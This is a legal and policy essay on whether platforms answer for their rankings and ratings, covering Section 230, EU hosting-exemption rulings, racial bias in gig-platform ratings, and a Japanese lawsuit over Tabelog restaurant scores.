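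Meta replies that the court denied its choices Section 230 protection because they are Meta's own, and First Amendment protection because they are not speech. It says both conclusions "cannot be right". They could both be right, because companies do many things that are neither publishing nor speech. For example, when the delivery company decides how long a courier may wait before it gives the order to someone else, the decision is its own and expresses nothing. Meta's comparison of its features to a newspaper's front page is a better argument, though it fits the order of posts better than a notification sent to bring a teenager back to an app.

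The argument for legal protection is even stronger for a supplier's rank. The Nevada court accepted that Section 230 protects platforms from claims that would change the mix of other people's content, and that the First Amendment protects the curation of content. A restaurant that asks a court to move it from fortieth place to tenth wants to change both the mix and the curation. The ruling might therefore protect a restaurant ranking, even though Meta wants the Supreme Court to overturn it.

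By Meta's count, federal appeals courts and state courts have split eight to four on Section 230, with the majority on Meta's side. In 2023, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the statute covers algorithmic recommendations. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which filed a brief in the Buffalo litigation, proposes an intermediate rule under which platforms would keep their immunity for recommendation algorithms unless the algorithm materially contributed to the alleged illegality by doing more than amplifying speech. This extends the reasoning of *Roommates.com* to recommendations. The rule would protect the delivery company's ranking by likely orders, because showing one lawful restaurant above another does not make either unlawful.

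A platform can lawfully plead both defences and see which one the judge accepts. But if it uses the First Amendment defence and tells judges that its ranking expresses its own editorial judgement, it can hardly tell the owner of the curry house, outside court, that the algorithm decided. The defence may defeat a claim for damages, but by making it the company also concedes most of what philosophers need in order to show that it is answerable for the ranking.

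### Why the Buffalo families lost

In May 2022 a gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued several technology companies, saying the companies had helped to radicalise him by designing their services to promote extreme content and encourage compulsive use. A trial judge let the claims proceed in 2024, but Lindley's court reversed that decision in 2025. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026, as Peltz (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*.

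The law professor Goldman (2026) explains in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that the majority dismissed the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit because the families had not adequately alleged proximate cause. This is the legal requirement that a harm be closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct. The majority wrote that the shooting was not "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed their platforms, and was so extraordinary that it broke the chain of causes. The majority did not rely on the view that at least one defence always works, though the result appears to support it.

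The court did rely on Section 230 to decide the claims against Amazon, its streaming service Twitch, Discord and the message board 4chan. The families argued that these services had lost that protection by being addictive, but they never specified the addictive features in their complaint.

Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the majority's fourth vote, agreed with the three dissenters that the families had properly alleged that Meta, Google and Reddit wrongfully designed addictive products. She joined the majority because those products had allegedly harmed the gunman, who then planned the murders himself. A footnote in the majority opinion limits the ruling to those unusual facts. Halligan also doubted that the court's established test for Section 230, which protects a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", resolves many questions about modern platforms. New York's highest court so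 left open whether a platform can lack both defences.

Causation would be a smaller obstacle for a supplier. Someone else spent months planning the murders after a video was recommended, but the only step between a restaurant's demotion and its lost orders is a customer choosing from the top of the list, as Expedia's customers tended to do and as the platform expects. A restaurant would struggle to prove how many orders it had lost, but it could easily show that losing some was foreseeable. It would still have to identify a legal duty that the platform had broken.

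### Neutrality in the European Union

European law protects platforms on narrower terms. Under the hosting exemption, which dates from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a service that stores information for its users is not liable for unlawful content it doesn't know about, provided it removes the content quickly once it finds out. The Digital Services Act replaced those provisions but largely kept the rules. Unlike under Section 230, a service loses this protection if it ignores a valid warning about an unlawful listing.

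The service must also be neutral. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) traces this test to a case about Google's advertising, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union asked whether the company's role was "merely technical, automatic and passive". If so, the law presumes that the service neither knows about nor controls the information. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the same court said that a marketplace could lose the exemption by helping sellers optimise how their offers appeared or by promoting those offers. For 15 years after that, platforms could argue that automated ranking did not remove the exemption.

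On 16 June 2026 the Court made that argument much harder to make. It was deciding two French cases together. In one, Czech companies challenged a French rule that made pornographic websites verify users' ages. In the other, Coyote System, which runs a driving app, challenged a ban on relaying its users' alerts about certain roadside police checks. The Court mostly considered when France could apply such rules to companies based in other member states. It also had to consider the hosting exemption, because Coyote's users had supplied the alerts.

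The Court held that a service has control over information if it uses an algorithm to decide under what conditions, how and in which order of priority to show it. The law firm Dirkzwager's *New CJEU judgment* quotes a qualification that the press release omits: the service must do this "in its own interest or that of its service". The Court also distinguished such an algorithm from one that only categorises or indexes. A website that lists restaurants alphabetically would presumably remain neutral, but the delivery company's ranking probably would not, because the company designed it to produce more orders. In its press release *Member States may require age verification for users of pornographic websites* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union adds that a government may be able to forbid the alerts even if the exemption applies. The exemption protects a company from liability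 for what users have posted but does not guarantee the right to go on showing it.

Two later rulings suggest that the judgment will reach well beyond driving apps. On 16 July the Court decided *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, a case involving Italy's communications regulator. YouTube shares advertising revenue with some creators after examining their channels, and the Court held that Google could not use the exemption for those channels. The Court applied the June judgment, according to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*. A marketplace that vets sellers before taking a commission may be in a similar position, though selling goods is not the same as sharing advertising revenue and the Court did not rule on such marketplaces.

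On 17 September a German court held Meta liable for fake advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements used another business's trademarked logo and pictures of its founder to promote allegedly fraudulent investments. *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the judges relied on the June judgment and held that Meta controlled the advertisements through its algorithms and advertising practices.

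A platform can also lose the exemption for reasons unrelated to ranking. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, an unknown user of a Romanian marketplace posted an advertisement, with a woman's photograph and telephone number, that falsely presented her as offering sexual services. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that the hosting exemption cannot excuse a company from its duties under EU data-protection law. It left the exemption available for other kinds of claim, and Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, called the damage to platforms' protection significant but its extent unclear.

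### Is deciding the order really control?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thinks the June judgment confuses control over the order of content with control over the content itself. Every host has some power over what users post, so if that power were enough to lose the exemption, the exemption would protect almost nobody. EFF notes that in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) the Court considered a platform that ranked and recommended videos by algorithm, but assumed that it could generally use the exemption. When the EU negotiated the Digital Services Act, legislators also rejected proposals to take the exemption away from platforms that organise or promote content.

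The wording of the June judgment offers a partial answer. A company that orders listings to increase its own sales has a stake in which ones customers see, unlike a passive host. *L'Oréal v eBay* had already treated promoting sellers' offers as an active role, and EFF accepts that *YouTube and Cyando* mainly concerned knowledge rather than control. The argument from drafting history is harder to answer. The Digital Services Act contains detailed rules for recommendation algorithms, which suggests that legislators expected platforms to use them and keep the exemption. Nearly every commercial platform ranks in its own interest, so a literal reading of the Court's test would deny the exemption to nearly all of them. National courts could avoid this result by asking whether the ranking played a real part in the harm, as the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes for Section 230.

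EFF also fears that platforms will remove lawful content to be safe. On a marketplace, this would hurt new sellers. Suppose a marketplace expects to earn €500 from each new seller, but one in 200 offers unlawful goods that cost it €150,000 in damages. The expected loss is €750 per new seller, so the marketplace would do better to turn them all away, including the 199 in 200 who are honest. If only one established seller in 10,000 caused the same loss, the expected loss would be €15 each, and the marketplace would keep them. A check that caught nine in ten of the bad newcomers would cut the expected loss per new seller to €75 and make the rest worth admitting, as long as the check was cheap. Clare Francis of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects the law to treat marketplaces that curate and promote products more like retailers, which choose what they stock.

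Johnson, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that algorithms run automatically, that nobody at a platform reviews every item, and that treating ranking as evidence of knowledge would require platforms to know about everything unlawful on their services. This misses the Court's reasoning, which requires a service to lack both knowledge and control. A company that has never seen an advertisement can still have built the system that decides who sees it. The delivery company was in the same position with the curry house.

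Johnson also argues that fraudsters are the real culprits and that punishing platforms does not deter them. But a platform that is liable for fraudulent advertisements has a reason to check advertisers before it takes their money, which could stop some fraud even if no fraudster were caught. Holding the platform liable also doesn't excuse the fraudster. Johnson is more persuasive about side effects. Small businesses benefit from advertising that reaches only likely customers, and if platforms responded to liability by making their targeting cruder, those businesses would get less for their money. However, the judgment leaves platforms free to rank and target, at the risk of being held liable for some of the unlawful content they promote.

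FitzGerald (2026) argues in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the judgment, taken at face value, destroys Europe's equivalent of Section 230, and that the Court has not explained why. EFF also complains that the judges wrote remarkably little about the purpose of the exemption. A defender could reply that Europe never had a full equivalent, since platforms have always lost the exemption by ignoring warnings or taking an active role. Losing it also doesn't make them liable. As Baneke and colleagues explain, liability has to come from some other national or EU law. The consequences may therefore be milder than "destroys" implies, but this reply doesn't supply the missing explanation. A court that changes the position of almost every large platform in a case about traffic alerts should explain why the change serves the purpose of the law.

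### What suppliers gain when a platform loses its protection

All these rulings concern content that was, or was claimed to be, unlawful or harmful, such as a dangerous video, a fraudulent advertisement, a false listing, or a warning that helps drivers avoid the police. Most suppliers who complain about their rank are not complaining about content of this kind. The restaurants ranked above the curry house have accurate menus and honest reviews. The hosting exemption protects platforms against liability for users' unlawful information, and here there is none. Even if the delivery company lost the exemption, the curry house would still need a law that forbade the company to rank it fortieth.

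The June judgment does help suppliers when unlawful content takes their customers. For example, a marketplace might put a counterfeit phone charger at the top of its results, above the genuine one. Under the older understanding of the exemption, the marketplace could wait to act until the genuine seller told it about the fake. Now that seller can argue that the marketplace controlled the listing from the start. Whether the seller then wins damages depends on trademark law or some other rule. The business whose logo appeared in the fake Facebook advertisements benefited in a similar way, although its complaint was that others had misused its name, which would have applied even if it had lost no customers.

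A supplier who simply wants more exposure needs a legal basis beyond the fact that the ranking is the platform's own act. A contract might promise a certain place on the page, competition law might forbid a dominant platform to favour itself, and discrimination law might forbid any platform to disadvantage suppliers on grounds such as race. Each of these has its own legal tests.

In the United States, treating a ranking as the platform's own act could make an outcome duty harder to impose. Congress can amend Section 230, but it cannot override the First Amendment by statute. Suppose a state required delivery companies to give restaurants in their first year at least 10% of the places on the first page. A company could argue that the state was dictating what it must recommend, as Florida had dictated what newspapers must print. The company might lose, because *Moody* left open how far the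 First Amendment protects algorithms that only predict what customers want. But the more convincingly the restaurants showed that the ranking reflected the company's own judgement, the stronger the company's defence would be.

A process duty, such as a duty to explain a ranking, is easier to defend. The Florida and Texas laws in *Moody* also required platforms to explain to users why they had removed a post, and the Supreme Court indicated that such a requirement is unconstitutional only if it unduly burdens the platform's expression. A state law requiring the delivery company to tell the curry house why it had fallen to fortieth place would have a reasonable chance of passing that test, because the company could still recommend whichever restaurants it liked.

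## Must a platform answer for its customers' prejudice?

A ranking formula can disadvantage suppliers because of their race or sex without using any information about either. If some passengers give a Black driver four stars for a ride that would have earned a white driver five, the Black driver's average falls, and the platform treats the lower average as a sign of worse service. This can happen even if nobody at the company is prejudiced. Few people would defend a platform that itself marked suppliers down for their race, but it is harder to say whether the same duty not to discriminate covers prejudice that enters the formula through customers' ratings.

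### From a passenger's stars to a closed account

*Discriminating Tastes* (Rosenblat, Levy and colleagues, 2016) describes how Uber used ratings at the time. Passengers rated each ride from one to five stars, and a driver's score was usually the average of the last 500 rated trips. Drivers whose average fell below about 4.6 risked "deactivation" (suspension or permanent removal). Many passengers didn't know this and may have thought four stars was a good rating.

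Suppose a driver would average 4.65 over 500 trips if passengers rated without prejudice. If seven passengers, only 1.4% of the total, give one star instead of five out of prejudice, the driver loses 28 stars and the average drops to 4.594. Milder prejudice has the same effect if it is more common, since 26 passengers who each took off one star would also bring the average below the 4.6 threshold. A driver with an average of 4.9 would keep the account in either case, so the threshold does most harm to drivers already close to it.

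Ratings also affected drivers who kept their accounts. Uber offered some of them guaranteed hourly pay if they maintained a high rating. Solon Barocas, one of Rosenblat's co-authors, said in a talk recorded in Mechanism Design for Social Good's *Bias and Diversity I* (2017) that lower-rated drivers were also matched with fewer passengers. On Airbnb and eBay, by contrast, ratings mostly inform other users, who decide whom to deal with. Customers can also discriminate without rating anyone, by choosing somebody else after seeing a supplier's photograph.

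### Prices, reviews and search positions

In *Digital Discrimination* (2014), Edelman and Luca looked for this last kind of discrimination in the prices of 3,752 Airbnb listings in New York. They hired people online to judge each host's race from the profile picture and the quality of the home from its photographs. Black hosts charged $107 a night on average and other hosts $144. Much of the difference came from location, size and other features of the homes, but after Edelman and Luca allowed for what guests could see on the site, non-Black hosts still charged about 12% more for a similar place. Later research cited in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (Smit and Santos, 2026) put the difference between white and Black hosts in the United States at 5–7%.

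The New York study covered only 259 listings with Black hosts, and it measured asking prices, not bookings. It also could not show why guests would pay less. Some may have disliked the idea of staying with a Black host, which economists call taste-based discrimination. Others may have assumed that a Black host's home would be worse in ways the listing didn't show, which is statistical discrimination. Better information about the home might change the behaviour of guests who made that assumption, but not of those who disliked the idea of a Black host.

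A field experiment on Airbnb provides firmer evidence of discrimination, but by suppliers against customers. In *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) created 20 guest accounts that differed only in name and used them to ask about roughly 6,400 listings in five American cities. Hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42% from guests with distinctively Black names. The gap was concentrated among hosts with no recent review from a Black guest. The names may also have suggested differences in social class.

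From the same experiment, Edelman and colleagues estimated that the median host who turned down a guest because of race gave up about $65–100 in revenue, after allowing for the chance of finding a replacement. In principle, competition should discourage such behaviour. But a customer who takes a star off a driver's rating out of prejudice loses no money, so rating systems lack even that pressure.

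Hannák, Wagner and colleagues studied ratings themselves in *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017). In late 2015 they collected the profiles of 3,707 workers on TaskRabbit, which arranges household jobs, and 9,788 on Fiverr, where freelancers work online. They compared workers with similar records on each site, using the race and sex that other people perceived from the workers' profile pictures.

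On Fiverr, workers perceived as Black had 38% fewer reviews than those perceived as white, and lower ratings. On TaskRabbit, white women had 10% fewer reviews than white men, and Black workers averaged 97% positive ratings, compared with 98% for white workers. The results for Asian workers on Fiverr are unclear, because the study's regression shows lower ratings while its summary reports higher ones.

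The researchers also searched TaskRabbit in ten large cities. Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers* reported that Black men held place 7.4 out of 15 on average and white men 6.5. White women also tended to rank lower than white men with similar records. Black women did not, and the disadvantaged groups varied by city, so one simple prejudice can't explain the whole pattern. On Fiverr, Hannák and colleagues found no link between search position and perceived race or sex.

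These are correlations, and the researchers could not see how well anyone had done the work. They thought TaskRabbit's search algorithm had probably picked up bias from customers' behaviour. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, TaskRabbit acknowledged that its ranking used reviews but said they carried relatively little weight. Fiverr disputed the findings.

### Thumbs instead of stars

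In *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025) used 69,971 observations from another company's home-services platform to compare outcomes before and after it replaced five-star ratings with a thumbs up or down. Under the old scale, non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work*. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the switch, the researchers no longer observed a racial gap in ratings or income, they reported in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*.

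A difference as small as 0.07 stars would result if seven in every hundred customers gave a non-white worker one star fewer than they would have given a white worker for the same job. If customers could choose only thumbs up or thumbs down, those seven would probably all choose thumbs up, and the difference would disappear. Botelho and colleagues similarly argue that the simpler scale makes customers focus on whether the work was good or bad, which leaves less room for their personal beliefs.

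A customer prejudiced enough to call good work bad can still press thumbs down, which may be why Black workers on TaskRabbit had worse ratings in 2015 even though TaskRabbit already used a thumbs-up/thumbs-down scale. The home-services platform also didn't assign the two scales at random, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed. But it didn't announce the switch, so customers and workers had no chance to adjust beforehand.

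One objection is that two rating options carry less information than five. The researchers reply that 85% of customers were already giving five stars, as Murray explains in an article for Rice University's business school. That is a fair reply for most jobs, but customers used the other 15% of ratings to record mediocre work, so the platform lost some useful detail.

### When prejudice makes itself look accurate

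Biased ratings may even create the differences in quality that they seem to measure. Smit and Santos built a mathematical model in which a platform shows each customer a short list of suppliers and the customer chooses one, preferring those with good ratings. Each job pays the supplier 1.2. Doing it well takes effort valued at 1, leaving a net gain of 0.2, while suppliers who make no effort keep the full 1.2 but always get a bad rating. In one group, suppliers who make an effort always get a good rating, but in the other, marginalised group, customers wrongly give a bad rating to some of those who do.

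Suppose customers wrongly give a marginalised supplier's good work a bad rating 30% of the time, and a good rating brings seven jobs for every one that a bad rating brings. A supplier in the favoured group earns 7 × 0.2, or 1.4, by making an effort and 1.2 by making none, so it is more profitable to make the effort. A marginalised supplier who makes an effort gets (0.7 × 7) + (0.3 × 1), or 5.2 jobs on average, and earns 5.2 × 0.2, or 1.04, compared with 1.2 for making no effort. The marginalised supplier therefore has a financial reason to do worse work, and anyone who then compared the two groups would conclude that the ratings had been right.

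This calculation leaves out competition between suppliers, which the full model includes. In one of Smit and Santos's scenarios, also with a 30% mistake rate, the platform reserved five of the ten places on its list for well-rated suppliers, and only the favoured group made an effort most of the time. When the platform reserved all ten places, both groups made an effort most of the time.

However, in another scenario, reserving more places for well-rated suppliers eventually harmed the marginalised group. Customers did better with each extra place, but biased ratings kept more marginalised suppliers off the list, which reduced their share of the work. A rule that shows the best-rated suppliers first passes on any prejudice in the ratings, even though it sounds neutral and treats suppliers with the same rating alike. The conflict between customers' and marginalised suppliers' interests largely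 disappeared when the platform could also reserve some places for marginalised suppliers.

The model is simplified: suppliers have only two ratings, which depend entirely on their latest job, and nobody joins or leaves the platform. The model shows how a seemingly neutral design could make outcomes less fair, but not how often this happens.

### Who arranged the encounter?

The researchers Karen Levy and Solon Barocas argue in *Designing Against Discrimination in Online Markets* (2018) that platforms largely control the circumstances in which users act on their prejudices, although, as platforms sometimes say, they can't control what users think. Platforms decide who meets whom, what each person learns about the other and how prominently ratings appear. According to the abstract, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Article on Designing Platforms–Like Uber, Airbnb–to Prevent Discrimination*, platforms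 "cannot divest themselves of this power". Even a company that displays photographs without considering discrimination has made a choice that affects it.

Levy and Barocas sort these choices into ten categories, covering a platform's policies, how it structures dealings between users, and how it monitors them. For example, Airbnb encourages hosts to offer "Instant Book", which lets guests book without the host's approval, so the host can't reject a guest because of a name. The neighbourhood website Nextdoor found that people were using its suspicious activity form to report non-white people, so it began asking for details of what was suspicious. Reports fell, but Barocas said it was unclear whether prejudice had fallen too or people disliked the longer form.

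Hiding information can also backfire. Levy gave the example of American "ban the box" policies, which removed questions about criminal records from job applications. Some employers then guessed from race who might have a record, and people of colour ended up worse off. If platforms remove photographs, customers may draw conclusions from names or neighbourhoods instead.

Levy and Barocas's argument about control is convincing, and it makes it difficult for a platform to call discrimination on its site a private matter between users. But it doesn't settle which design a platform should choose, because a photograph that reveals a host's race may also help a nervous guest trust a stranger. Edelman and Luca sensibly suggest distinguishing rentals of a whole flat, where the guest will hardly meet the host. The host's picture then offers little benefit and still gives guests an opportunity to discriminate.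 The case for a duty to change the design is strongest in situations like this, where customers would lose little.

### Preferences an employer may not serve

American employment law dealt with prejudiced customers long before there were platforms. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and customers' preferences are no excuse, as the labour-law blog OnLabor explains in a discussion of Uber. If they were, the law would fail wherever customers' prejudice was most common. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), a federal appeals court rejected an airline's argument that it could hire only women as cabin attendants because passengers preferred them. In 2010 another federal appeals court held that a nursing home had broken the law by respecting a resident's wish not to have Black carers.

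Rosenblat and colleagues argue that ratings provide a way around this rule. A restaurant manager who dismissed a waiter because diners disliked his race would have to think about race, and might leave evidence of it. A company that dismisses everyone rated below 4.6 can act on the same dislike without anyone there considering race, even though it could not lawfully choose to do this directly.

In *Discrimination by Algorithm*, Cunningham-Parmeter (2023) proposes that courts treat some customers as managers. If an algorithm automatically fires employees whose rating falls below a threshold, the employer has in effect given customers the power to fire. It should be strictly liable when customers use that power to discriminate, as employers often are when a supervisor does so. If the employer considers ratings but makes its own decision, customers are more like advisers, and the employer should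 be liable only if a biased rating influenced the decision.

The proposal puts responsibility on the company that wrote the rule, but it has two difficulties. In the earlier example, the seven prejudiced ratings led to the driver's dismissal only in combination with 493 others, so it is hard to call any of those seven passengers a manager. The proposal also gives companies an incentive to have an employee approve each dismissal with a click. Customers would then count as advisers again, though the same people might still lose their jobs. Courts would have to ask whether the employee really made a decision.

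### Suppliers who are not employees

A larger difficulty is that Title VII protects employees, not independent contractors. Uber classifies its American drivers as contractors, and most other suppliers on platforms, such as restaurants, hosts and sellers, are plainly not the platform's employees. The rule about customer preference therefore doesn't protect most of the people customers rate.

Employment law is not the only body of law that regulates work, as the law professor Zatz points out, and other laws may apply. Section 1981, a federal statute dating from 1866, forbids racial discrimination in making and carrying out contracts, including those with independent contractors. But the Supreme Court has held that it covers only intentional discrimination, and since 2020 claimants have had to show that they would not have suffered the loss but for their race. That is very hard to prove against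 a company that only averages customers' ratings. Some states go further. Rosenblat and colleagues cite a Minnesota statute that a court might apply to contractors.

EU law covers more of these suppliers, because its equality directives also apply to access to self-employment. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied one of them to a self-employed editor who said that Polish public television had stopped giving him work because of his sexual orientation. In 2017 the Court had held that a customer's wish not to be served by a woman in a headscarf could not count as a genuine requirement of her job.

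### Proving a disparate impact

Employees who can't prove intent may still have a claim for disparate impact, under which a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Suppose a company dismisses 50 of its 1,000 white drivers and 100 of its 1,000 Black drivers for low ratings. If race made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American agencies have used, could still miss the gap, because the company keeps 90% of Black drivers and 95% of white ones, and 90 is far more than four fifths of 95.

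The company could then reply that ratings are related to the job and necessary for its business. Rosenblat and colleagues think Uber would have a good case, since passengers' ratings let it supervise more than a million drivers around the world at little cost. The drivers would have to show that the company could do this in a less discriminatory way. The alternatives Rosenblat and colleagues suggested in 2016, such as regular driving tests or monitoring equipment, were expensive. The home-services study has since provided evidence for a much cheaper one, though a court might want to see it work for a ride-hailing company first.

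Drivers also need data that only the company has. This was an early obstacle for Thomas Liu, an Asian American driver from San Diego whom Uber had deactivated because of his rating. Liu sued in 2020, claiming that the rating system had a disparate impact on non-white drivers. In 2021, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the complaint but allowed Liu to amend it. Research on bias in other settings made the claim believable, but Liu, who could see only his own ratings, needed facts suggesting that Uber itself was removing non-white drivers at a higher rate.

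Government agencies can demand such data, but the federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. The doctrine is still part of Title VII, where Congress wrote it in 1991, so workers can still sue, but without the help of the agency best placed to find out what the company's records contain.

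### Job advertisements in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a stricter view of a platform that learned from its users. In February 2025 it ruled that Meta had discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex in how Facebook showed job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness had placed advertisements without targeting either sex. Facebook showed one for a receptionist overwhelmingly to women and one for a mechanic overwhelmingly to men. The Institute, whose rulings are not legally binding, said that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this.

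The people affected were potential applicants rather than suppliers rated by customers. The reasoning still matters for rankings, because Facebook chooses who sees an advertisement partly by predicting from past behaviour who will respond. If more women than men have clicked on advertisements for receptionists, the prediction may be accurate, but the Institute still expected Meta to correct the result. Under the same approach, a marketplace could not defend a ranking that disadvantaged women just by showing that it reflected customers' clicks.

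A duty on platforms to monitor their own results would also spare suppliers some of the trouble that Liu had, because platforms would have to collect the evidence that suppliers can't. Global Witness could run its test from outside because anyone can buy an advertisement and see a summary of who saw it, but nobody outside Uber can look up drivers' ratings by race.

### Does correcting a rating override an honest opinion?

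Ratings record how satisfied customers were, and a prejudiced customer may be sincerely dissatisfied. Rosenblat and colleagues accept that calling a biased rating an error would therefore be misleading, since a taxi ride has no correct number of stars. A platform that changed the rating would replace the customer's opinion with its own idea of what the customer should have felt.

That is a good reason not to rewrite what customers say, but a much weaker reason to let every opinion count towards a supplier's pay or dismissal. Platforms already set aside sincere ratings for other reasons. Uber told drivers in some cities that ratings from trips with very high surge prices would not count, presumably because passengers were punishing drivers for a price that Uber had set. The passengers' annoyance was sincere, but it was poor evidence about the drivers, who have no more control over a passenger's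 racism than over surge pricing.

Deciding which ratings to set aside is harder. Levy mentioned passengers who give lower ratings because a driver speaks little English or has an older car. Both may be more common among minority drivers, but many people would consider them legitimate concerns. If a platform raised every minority driver's score until the group averages matched, it would remove the effect of these differences along with the effect of prejudice. It might also break the law in the United States, since Title VII forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race, and a court might treat ratings the same way.

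Looking for prejudiced customers instead of adjusting drivers' scores also works poorly, unless a customer has rated a great many people. Suppose a passenger has rated ten white drivers and three Black ones, and gave low ratings only to two of the Black drivers. If the two low ratings were given at random, both would go to Black drivers about 4% of the time (3 of the 78 possible pairs). Among a million unprejudiced passengers with the same mix of rides and two low ratings each, more than 38,000 would look biased. Levy also found it ethically dubious for companies to decide which of their users discriminate most.

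Measures that apply to everyone avoid most of these problems. A platform can use a simpler scale, ask every customer who gives a low rating for a reason, or check speeding complaints against data from the driver's phone. Phone data can't show whether a driver was rude, and collecting more of it means watching drivers more closely. A platform can also have someone with real authority review the pattern of low ratings before it removes a supplier. These measures don't change customers' opinions or forbid customers to express them.

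The objection is more persuasive when customers choose for themselves. If a guest sees two similar flats and picks the white host's because of race, the platform could prevent that choice only by hiding the host's identity or taking the decision away from the guest. It may have good reason to hide the host's identity, but the guest still made the choice. When a company closes a driver's account because of passengers' ratings, the passengers have only rated the driver, and the company has decided what consequences those ratings have.

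## Can a business win damages because its rank or score fell?

A supplier who blames a ranking for lost business usually has to rely on competition law, unless it alleges race or sex discrimination. The barbecue chain that sued Tabelog won ¥38.4 million in 2022, lost it on appeal in 2024 and then lost again in Japan's Supreme Court. Two price-comparison companies did much better against Google in a German court, but they could show that Google had placed its own competing service above theirs.

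### The barbecue chain's claim

The chain's owner, Hanryumura, sued Kakaku.com in May 2020, a year after the formula change. It sought ¥639 million and an injunction to stop Kakaku.com from lowering its restaurants' scores because they belonged to a chain. The Tokyo High Court's published judgment, which redacts the details of the formula, sets out how Hanryumura calculated its loss. Customers who came through Tabelog spent about ¥458 million at its restaurants between June 2018 and February 2019, and ¥216 million in the same months a year later. The difference averaged ¥26.9 million a month, or ¥1.08 billion in lost sales over 40 months. Hanryumura then subtracted the costs it saved by serving fewer customers, which it put at 30.76% of sales, leaving a lost profit of ¥744 million.

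Kakaku.com replied that the score was only one possible cause. Most of those 40 months fell during the Covid-19 pandemic. Hanryumura also blamed the change for the closure of several restaurants, but according to Kakaku.com, the scores of three of those restaurants had fallen by only 0.07, 0.07 and 0.01 points.

The Tokyo District Court accepted the claim in principle but awarded far less than Hanryumura wanted. It estimated the loss for all 21 restaurants at ¥1.6 million a month and awarded two years' worth, according to Jiji Press' *食べログ評価下げ「優越地位乱用」 独禁法違反、3840万円賠償命令* (2022). The monthly loss it accepted is about 6% of the monthly fall in sales that Hanryumura later alleged in the High Court. The District Court also ordered Hanryumura to pay 24/25 of the costs of the case.

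The court refused the injunction, partly because diners do not choose restaurants by score alone. According to The Japan Times (2022), it also reasoned that the effect on sales might not last because diners would take the new formula into account. That prediction was optimistic, since Kakaku.com had not told diners that chains now scored lower, although the lawsuit had given the change some publicity.

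### Abuse of a superior bargaining position

Hanryumura won in the District Court under a rule of Japan's Antimonopoly Act that Jones Day distinguishes from the European ban on abusing a dominant position. Under the Japanese rule, a company need not dominate its market. According to the Japan Fair Trade Commission's guidelines, it is enough that the company is in a much stronger position than the particular business it deals with, so that the business has to accept even very unfavourable demands. A claimant has to establish four things:

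1. The company has a superior bargaining position over the claimant.
2. It made use of that position.
3. It set or changed the terms of their dealings, or carried them out, in a way that disadvantaged the claimant.
4. It did so unjustly, in the light of normal business practices.

Judges decide whether a company's position is superior by considering how much the claimant depends on the company, how strong the company is in its market, and how easily the claimant could go elsewhere. Hanryumura got an average of 31% of its sales through Tabelog. Both courts found Kakaku.com's position superior, although the company argued that several other restaurant sites were just as good and that a restaurant could stop paying for membership and still appear on Tabelog. The High Court added that Kakaku.com could raise or lower any listed restaurant's score on its own, whether or not the restaurant was a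 member.

Kakaku.com also argued that scores were not part of its dealings with restaurants, because it calculated them for diners and used the same formula for restaurants that paid it nothing. The High Court disagreed. It reasoned that a member pays for exposure, which can indirectly raise its score, so the score was closely connected to what the member was buying. A restaurant that had never joined might find that connection harder to prove.

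The High Court readily found that Kakaku.com had used its position to the chain's disadvantage, because the company could have predicted that the change would lower the 21 scores. The two courts disagreed only about whether the disadvantage was unjust.

### Where the two courts parted

The District Court thought the disadvantage was large, and that Hanryumura could not have planned for it because Kakaku.com had not announced the change or told the restaurants. According to slides from a 2024 legal seminar that compare the two judgments, the court also found no adequate evidence that singling out chains was a reasonable way to achieve the company's stated aims.

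On appeal to the High Court, Kakaku.com said for the first time that it had introduced a new method of calculation on the day it lowered chains' scores, and that it had lowered them to prevent a problem the new method would have caused. Hanryumura objected that the company gave this explanation only after losing. The judges believed Kakaku.com, and reasoned that a defendant with a secret formula may decide how much of it to reveal. They then assessed the new method, the lower scores for chains and a measure against fake reviews as a single change.

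That decision helped Kakaku.com a good deal. A rule that lowers a restaurant's score because its owner has another restaurant looks arbitrary on its own, but it looks more like routine maintenance of the scoring system when it is part of a package meant to bring scores closer to ordinary diners' opinions and remove the influence of fake reviews. The High Court held that these aims were reasonable and that the company had not gone too far in pursuing them. It also suggested that the old scores might have been too high because chains collect so many reviews.

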